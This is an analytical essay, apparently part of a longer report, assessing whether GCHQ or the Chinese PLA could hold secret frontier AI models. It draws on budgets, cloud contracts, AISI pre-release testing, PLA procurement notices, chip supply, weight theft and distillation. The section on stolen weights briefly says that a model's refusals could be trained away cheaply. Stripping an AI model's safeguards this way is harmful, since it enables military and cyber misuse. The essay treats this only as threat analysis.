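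The committee has since written a report on the agencies' use of cloud technology, which might answer some of the questions about their computers. Starmer (2026), in *Intelligence and Security Committee*, told Parliament as prime minister that he had received the report in January and that the government had replied in March. Neither document is public.

Another group of MPs has complained about secrecy over Britain's plans for its own technology. According to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*, they thought the secrecy probably hid nothing from Russia or China but kept British companies uninformed. They suggested that ministers could share the plans in confidence with the Intelligence and Security Committee. The MPs were worried about what Britain lacked, although someone who suspects a secret British model could point to this secrecy.

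### What the agencies could afford

GCHQ shares a budget with MI5, the domestic security service, and MI6, the foreign intelligence service. The three agencies together spent £5.21 billion in the year to March 2025, including £1.39 billion of capital spending, according to the UK government's *Security and Intelligence Agencies Financial Statement 2024-25* (2025). This total, the latest published, is about $7 billion at $1.35 to the pound, which is less than Anthropic's computing bill for a single quarter.

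GCHQ's share of the three intelligence agencies' funding is secret. GCHQ employed about 44% of their staff in March 2024, and 44% of the funding would be £2.3 billion. The true figure could be higher, since intercepting communications takes a lot of equipment.

The table applies the illustrative costs from the American case to the whole shared budget:

| Secret program | Cost | Share of the three agencies' spending |
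|---|---|---|
| A small project that mostly copies known methods, for one year | £3.7 billion | 71% |
| 30,000 H100 chips, without buildings or staff | £0.8 billion | 15% |
| One large training run, without the research behind it | £0.4 billion | 7% |

GCHQ could not have paid for the first of these without severe cuts to all three agencies. A single training run is more plausible, since the agencies spent £460 million less than Parliament had authorized that year, which would have covered one. But one run would not keep GCHQ at the frontier for long, and if the government wanted to hide a larger project, the money would have to come from somewhere else.

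### Cloud contracts and computers

In 2021, the Financial Times reported that GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 would store secret information on Amazon's cloud. IT Pro's *UK spy agencies supercharge espionage efforts with AWS data deal* said the deal gave them Amazon's AI tools and quick translation of audio recordings. *UK Intelligence Agencies and the Commercial Cloud*, from the defense think tank RUSI, called the deal a significant departure from their tradition of using in-house systems.

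The move to the cloud was slow. Delays to MI6's cloud project cost £16.9 million in 2022–23, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee, and MI5 did not get its own project's outline business case approved until May 2024. The committee doesn't name the platform, though Amazon's is the obvious candidate.

The Ministry of Defence has a separate contract with Google for a cloud that can hold secret data. *Military Intelligence* (Pollard, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, values the contract at £400 million and dates it September 8, 2025. The full sum would buy about 15,000 H100s, half the number that could train a typical 2026 Claude model in three months, but most of it is presumably for ordinary storage and computing.

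These contracts let British agencies run company models on secret data. But no public source gives the number of AI chips in either cloud or in GCHQ's own buildings, or lists the models running there. A cluster of 10,000 H100s is small enough that GCHQ could conceivably have one at its Cheltenham headquarters without outsiders knowing.

Britain's public AI computers are much smaller than the companies'. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, was the country's most powerful when it opened in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 200 times as much computing power. Isambard-AI would need more than 16 months to perform 10²⁶ operations. Many researchers share it, and they would notice if somebody took it over.

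BAE Systems, Britain's largest defense company, argued in June 2026 that the country should have its own frontier model (*Why the UK needs its own ‘Frontier’ AI model*, 2026). Cosine, one of the companies selected for the government's £500 million Sovereign AI program, is training a coding model for delivery in late 2026, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. BAE is one of the organizations helping to shape that model, so it has an interest in the idea. Its argument suggests that a major defense contractor did not know of any existing British frontier model, though GCHQ would not necessarily have told it about one.

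### The AI Security Institute

The British government's best-documented access to unreleased models is through the AI Security Institute (AISI), a state research body. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that AISI had more than a hundred technical experts. Companies give it models voluntarily, and its staff test what the models can do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, AISI staff found in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete their simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

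The intelligence agencies helped start this work. AISI grew out of an AI Taskforce the government set up in 2023, and GCHQ's director sat on the Taskforce's advisory board. The Intelligence and Security Committee disclosed that a research program shared by the agencies gave the Taskforce expertise and money, but it redacted the amount. One aim was to speed up the use of AI in the national security community.

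GCHQ remains linked to the AI Security Institute (AISI). In its write-up of the Mythos tests, AISI called the staff of GCHQ's cyber security centre "our colleagues". The two organizations are also working out how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). GCHQ can therefore almost certainly find out what AISI learns about a model before the public can.

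This gives GCHQ knowledge, but probably not much capability, because permission to test a model doesn't cover using it to spy. To spy with an unreleased model, GCHQ staff would have to give it real targets and secret data, and the company might be able to see both if the model ran on the company's computers. Still, AISI's testers learn how to get the most out of new models, and GCHQ could use those techniques as soon as it had its own access. The detailed terms of AISI's access are not public, so a wider arrangement cannot be ruled out.

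### British access to Mythos

In April 2026, British officials were negotiating with Anthropic to give some companies, mainly financial firms, supervised access to Mythos through AISI, according to Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026). There is good evidence that the NSA was using Mythos that spring, but no public evidence that GCHQ was.

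Britain's access soon proved to depend on the American government. When the United States banned foreign use of Mythos 5 in June, the ban covered Britain. AISI later got to test the model, but Anthropic released its successor, Mythos 5.1, on September 1 without giving it to the institute first. The Financial Times found that comparable American organizations did get access, according to The Next Web. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist.

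OpenAI was still cooperating at that point. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro that AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). But later in September the White House asked both companies to hold new models back from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

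The dispute had eased by October 12, when Narayan said that AISI would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The Cabinet Office announced the same day that AISI was testing the latest generation of models after work with the developers and the US government. This suggests that Washington had a say in the outcome. If American officials get access first, the NSA will usually see a new model before anyone in Britain does.

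### What the NSA could share

The NSA, GCHQ's closest ally, might be able to give it AI capability that it couldn't build itself. The two agencies have shared intelligence since 1946 under a formal agreement that covers methods and techniques as well as intercepted messages. In her lecture, Keast-Butler said that British and American staff still work side by side in each other's offices. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that GCHQ's analysts used XKeyscore, an NSA system for searching intercepted data, and that the NSA had paid GCHQ at least £100 million over three years.

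Results would be the easiest thing for the NSA to share with GCHQ. If the NSA used Mythos to find a flaw in a Russian network, it could tell GCHQ about the flaw or pass on the intelligence it collected, and GCHQ would benefit without using the model itself. Outsiders would have almost no way to detect this. The NSA could also run searches on GCHQ's behalf, or share software it had written to help a model with intelligence work.

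Sharing the model itself would be harder. Anthropic owns the weights of Mythos, and the NSA might not have a copy it could pass on. The June export ban would also have been an obstacle. The two governments could have privately made an exception for GCHQ, but there is no public evidence that they did.

GCHQ would be one of the most likely outsiders to know if the NSA had secretly trained its own frontier model. British officials' alarm at losing early access to Mythos 5.1 is weak evidence against such a model, because they would have had less to worry about if Britain could borrow an equally good one from the NSA. But the officials who spoke to the press may not have known what GCHQ had.

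## What is known about the People's Liberation Army

The PLA appears to get its language models from Chinese companies, much as the Pentagon gets its from American ones. Most of the evidence comes from notices telling potential suppliers what the PLA wants to buy. These describe many small purchases in detail, but a large secret project would probably not appear in them.

### Why the Chinese case is different

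Outsiders know a lot about the American agencies because the Pentagon has to itemize its requests to Congress, Anthropic sued the government, and officials complained to reporters about missing chips. China's government announces one defense total a year and no figure for AI. In December 2026, CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* covered a Washington consultancy's estimate that China spends more on military equipment than the United States. Such estimates rely on incomplete information, so they could easily miss a few billion dollars for AI.

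No Chinese AI company is known to have publicly refused the PLA in the way Anthropic refused the Pentagon. The PLA does punish suppliers openly. SecurityWeek's *China's Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement Bans* reports that the PLA has suspended or barred more than a dozen leading cybersecurity companies since 2024. But the bans were for misconduct in bidding, so they reveal little about how the PLA uses the companies' products.

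A Chinese company would also find it harder than an American one to refuse to help the military. A 2017 law requires organizations to support the state's intelligence work, and the government's policy of military-civil fusion encourages civilian companies and universities to help the PLA. The PLA could therefore get a company's unreleased model without a public contract or a lawsuit. There is no public evidence that it has done so, and Beijing has a reason not to take chips and researchers from its best AI companies, because that would make them less able to compete with American ones.

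### How researchers read the notices

The PLA opened a procurement website in January 2015, partly to help private companies enter the defense market, according to IBTimes UK's *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent*. Researchers mainly use requests for proposals and award notices. A request for proposals describes what a unit wants, often with a budget and a deadline. An award notice names the winner and usually gives the price.

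The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has studied thousands of both kinds of notice from 2023 and 2024. Its researchers searched for AI-related keywords and used a language model to identify which documents were actually about AI. They defined AI broadly enough to include drones, virtual reality and logistics software, so most of the notices have nothing to do with chatbots.

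McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 award notices, which named 1,560 different winners. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92 contracts, and China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90. iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition company iFlytek, won 20, including one for a system to process and translate speech. Companies without declared state ownership made up almost three quarters of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, but iFlytek Digital was the only one of these companies to win at least 20.

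The 2,090 notices that included a price totaled $535.5 million over two years, an average of about $256,000 each. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that total on computing and infrastructure about every five days. The published contracts did not pay for a frontier model, though nobody would expect a contract for a secret one to be published.

In a second study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) read requests for proposals drawn from a set of more than 9,000. Most had small budgets, and many gave the supplier only three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. Units wanted software to find submarines, make deepfakes and control more than 80 aircraft at once. One unit wanted to combine several models, including "large foundation models", to analyze news and government sources, a much smaller task than training a frontier model.

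Another unit wanted AI to test encryption methods, including ciphers with the same basic structure as DES. Such tests could help China protect its own messages or read other countries'. The requests don't show whether any of these projects succeeded.

Both CSET datasets end in December 2024, just before DeepSeek became famous, so later studies are more useful on language models. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, examined the PLA's use of DeepSeek. Cheung read several hundred tenders published over six months of 2025. According to DroneXL (2025), a dozen PLA tenders from that year named DeepSeek and only one named Qwen, Alibaba's model family.

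Reuters saw the study early and separately reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. It acknowledges in its Taipei Times article (2025) that it could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen.

### What happened to the notices

The requests that Probasco and colleagues read are no longer online, and the researchers left out references to particular documents because the material was sensitive, so others can't easily check their quotations. The PLA had already shown concern about leaks. In March 2024 it punished a tendering agency for forwarding procurement notices over WeChat and keeping classified files on ordinary computers, according to Global Times (2024), a Chinese state newspaper.

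The PLA doesn't seem to have bought less AI. McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 AI award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. Researchers have also found requests from 2025 and January 2026, so publication did not stop altogether. But fewer notices are available, and outsiders can no longer tell whether that reflects less buying or more secrecy.

The notices were incomplete even when they were easy to find. The CSET datasets contain no classified documents, and a company that does well in a public tender may later get contracts that the PLA offers by invitation only. A contract to train a secret frontier model would almost certainly be invitation-only.

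### The models the PLA uses

The PLA's best-known early language model, ChatBIT, was adapted from Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Six researchers from three institutions, two of them under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT in June 2024, according to a Reuters report carried by the Taipei Times (2024). The researchers adapted the model to gather intelligence and answer questions about military operations. Llama 2 was almost a year old by then, and the 13-billion-weight version was not the largest. ChatBIT shows that PLA researchers could fine-tune a model, a skill that many university students also have.

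Chinese models have since become good enough to replace Llama. The table lists some of the PLA's requests. The first and last come from a November 2026 report by two US House committees, which IANS summarizes in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The others come from McFaul and Bresnick's April 2026 article, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

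| Date of request | Model | What the PLA wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A model for an office network that staff could adapt |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek | A cyber training range with "intelligent attack" |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | Research on electromagnetic and infrared signals |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing and analysis of flight paths |
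| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Servers for a command system |

The PLA has also explored using Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models on isolated networks to write software and run agents, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). Open-weight models suit such networks because the PLA can run them without sending prompts to a company.

Some weapons makers also advertise their use of DeepSeek. In February 2025 the state-owned company Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek and could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour, according to TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025). Landship, which supplies AI for such vehicles, claimed that its DeepSeek-based system could quickly find targets in satellite images. These are sales claims, and OODA Loop's *How China Could Use DeepSeek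 for an Era of War* notes that how extensively China has deployed such systems is a state secret. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes a continuing debate in the PLA, in which some powerful institutions support DeepSeek and others doubt its usefulness.

Any contractor can download DeepSeek's models, so a tender that names DeepSeek doesn't prove that the company was involved. The evidence of a direct link between the PLA and Zhipu, a leading Beijing developer, is slightly better. The House committees reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that this meant the unit had a channel to the company, but did not report what the visitors discussed. The visits could have been about early access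 to a model, a routine purchase or something else.

The PLA is trying to host and adapt open-weight models built by companies. If it succeeds, the adaptation and the data will be secret, but not the original weights, which anyone can download.

### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Any model the PLA buys at home can be only as good as Chinese companies can make. In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited this figure in testimony to Congress. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, which Epoch AI estimated were about four months behind the best closed models in early 2026.

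The gap can look smaller on individual tests. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that Zhipu's GLM-5 had scored just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (CNAS (2026)). GLM-5 came out in February 2026, two months after GPT-5.2. But developers can prepare their models for well-known tests, so a two-month gap probably understates the difference in everyday work.

Hacking ability matters more to a military. In September 2026, an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks on software about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) cites this in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, which concludes that it is no longer safe to assume China is six months behind in cybersecurity. The gap in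 this example is only slightly shorter than six months, but the PLA could download the model immediately and use it without the restrictions that Anthropic put on Mythos.

The best Chinese models available in late 2026 were probably four to seven months behind the best American models on sale. American companies' internal models were two to six months further ahead, so as a rough estimate, the PLA's suppliers may have been six months to a year behind the frontier. Chinese companies have unreleased models too. If Zhipu or DeepSeek gave the PLA one of these, the military could have better models than the Chinese public but would probably still be behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

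Outsiders can estimate the gap because Chinese companies publish many of their models. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones, which would make the gap harder to estimate.

### A secret military cluster

The PLA has more experience building large computers than most militaries. Its National University of Defense Technology built Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2016. China has since stopped entering its newest machines in the international ranking, so outsiders know much less about them. Engineers designed the Tianhe machines mainly for scientific simulation, but a military with this experience could presumably also run an AI cluster.

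China has enough chips for an undisclosed training cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* lists roughly 1.1 million chips there without naming their owners, and a cluster of 30,000 H100s would be less than 3% of these. The government could buy the chips through an ordinary company or order a company to lend them. China's power companies are mostly state-owned, so the government could also withhold the cluster's electricity records.

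American export controls have made the best chips harder to get but haven't kept them out of China. DeepSeek alone reportedly used tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips, according to an April 2025 House report covered in HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. In November 2026 the House Select Committee on China described sophisticated smuggling networks in another report, summarized in *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026). The Trump administration also loosened the controls in December 2025 by creating a way for Nvidia to get licenses to sell China its H200, which is more powerful than the H100.

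The PLA could also use Chinese chips. GLM-5 can run on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and Zhipu reportedly uses them for training too. Cheung told Reuters that the PLA was turning to domestic chips. Reuters could not confirm this, but its own review found PLA affiliates using Huawei chips. Building a secret cluster from Huawei chips would not require smuggling, but it would leave fewer chips for Chinese companies, which also want them.

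The PLA's public requests suggest that at least some of its units have little computing power. The May 2025 request in the table was for sixteen H100s, which would take about 470 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. In July 2024 another unit asked to rent 10 million "core hours" on a supercomputer with older Nvidia chips. Even if each core hour meant an hour on an A100, one of the two chips the request named, the rental would provide only about 5% of that computation. But these units might not know about a secret cluster elsewhere, just as an American purchasing office might not know about a secret model.

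A bigger national project would be harder to hide. The 1.1 million chips attributed to China are roughly equal to Colossus 2, a single American site. Epoch AI had given China a larger share, 15% of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025. But that estimate came from a dataset with many gaps, and American companies have added a huge number of chips since. To catch up with Anthropic, the PLA would have to take a large part of China's chip supply. Chinese companies would then have trouble training models, yet they kept releasing strong ones throughout 2026.

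A secret PLA cluster is therefore quite possible, but it alone would not put the PLA ahead. PLA researchers would have to use the methods Chinese companies know or find better ones themselves. They would probably produce a model about as good as DeepSeek's or Zhipu's, and the PLA can already download those.

### Stolen weights

Stealing the weights of an American company's best internal model is the only one of the three routes that could quickly give the PLA a model equal to the true frontier. A single file would contain the results of all the company's spending on chips and research. The Soviet Union caught up this way after its spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, a close copy, exploded four years later. A stolen model could be ready to use much sooner, within days.

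The theft could also stay secret, because the company would still have its own copy and might not notice. A small PLA team could run the stolen model on the sixteen H100s from the May 2025 request if the model had no more than about a trillion weights. If the model refused military work, the team could retrain it. The House committees estimate that removing the safeguards from an open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Someone with stolen weights could use the same methods.

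China's interest in American AI secrets is well documented. At a House hearing in June 2026, witnesses said that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). In 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working with Chinese companies. The files contained designs and software rather than a frontier model's weights, and there is no well-documented public case of the PLA obtaining such weights.

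Chinese developers have also gone to great trouble to collect answers from American models, which they would have had less reason to do if they had those models' weights. This is some evidence that stolen weights do not circulate among Chinese companies, but we can infer little from it about whether Chinese intelligence has any. A spy service with a copy of Mythos would probably not share it with a company, since the company's next model might reveal the theft.

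Stealing an American model would also give the Chinese government only a temporary lead over Chinese companies. The stolen copy would not improve when the American company released a better model, so the government would have to steal again every few months or train the copy further itself.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a better one, the teacher. A language model gives each possible next token a probability. If the teacher gives token *i* the probability *pᵢ* and the student gives it *qᵢ*, training can reduce

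−Σ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*

which is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Someone who has the teacher's weights can use all these probabilities. A customer using a chatbot usually sees only the token the teacher chose, so the student learns less from each answer and needs many more of them. This is one reason why distillation is a poor substitute for stolen weights.

PLA researchers distill American models. Baptista (2026), *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that found researchers using the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. They were mostly making small, specialized models, according to a copy of the article at MyJoyOnline. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* adds that such models can run on local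 machines. They could be useful in a drone or at a remote base, but they are not frontier models, because each copies a large model in only one subject.

Companies distill on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of collecting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fake accounts, and OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek. But Anthropic said it had no evidence that the Chinese government directly coordinated the campaigns, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. The Trump administration later claimed that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to make Kimi K3. China's government has rejected such accusations in a press release listed among the translations on CSET's *Reports* page.

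The PLA benefits from distillation by Chinese companies, even if it had no part in it, because it can use the resulting models. Distillation still requires a strong base model and enough chips to train it. Companies can also distill only models they can access, which rules out an American model that its developer uses only internally. Distillation can explain how Chinese companies stay a few months behind at lower cost, but it isn't a likely way for the PLA to get ahead.

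### What American officials say

The Pentagon's latest annual report on China's military, the 25th, is dated December 23, 2025 (Erickson, 2025, *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*). It says that Chinese companies and universities "narrowed the performance gap" with the leading American language models in 2024. The Pentagon expected the PLA to use such models to write code for cyber operations, answer commanders' questions and tailor propaganda. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes the passage, which says that military-civil fusion gives the PLA "an opportunity" to put private companies' advances into military systems. That opportunity does not show that the PLA has a secret frontier model. The report's account of the models, which covers 2024, was also about two years old by December 2026.

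A senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, and pointed to more than 150 procurement records for the PLA and other entities. Republican committee chairmen used the statement in a December 2025 letter asking the Pentagon to list DeepSeek as a Chinese military company, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar, Crawford Lead Letter Asking Pentagon to List DeepSeek* (2025). But the procurement records may mention DeepSeek only because a buyer wanted its free models, and the public hasn't seen stronger evidence that the company helped willingly.

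Officials who warn about Chinese AI often want funding or policy changes. The Pentagon wants money from Congress, and the House committees want to restrict Chinese models in federal work and important infrastructure. Some researchers also have policy aims. McFaul and Bresnick, for example, wrote their article to support limits on chip exports. American officials have overestimated a rival before. In the late 1950s, many feared that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, until Corona satellite photographs and other intelligence showed that it had very few.

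These incentives make it more significant that officials have described the PLA as a user of commercial models. If they had good evidence that it had secretly trained a better one, some of them would have a strong reason to publicize it. They might still withhold it to protect a spy or an intercepted message, and the House committees put part of their November report in a classified annex. McFaul and Bresnick, who rely on public documents, write that to their knowledge companies rather than the government are developing China's most capable models.
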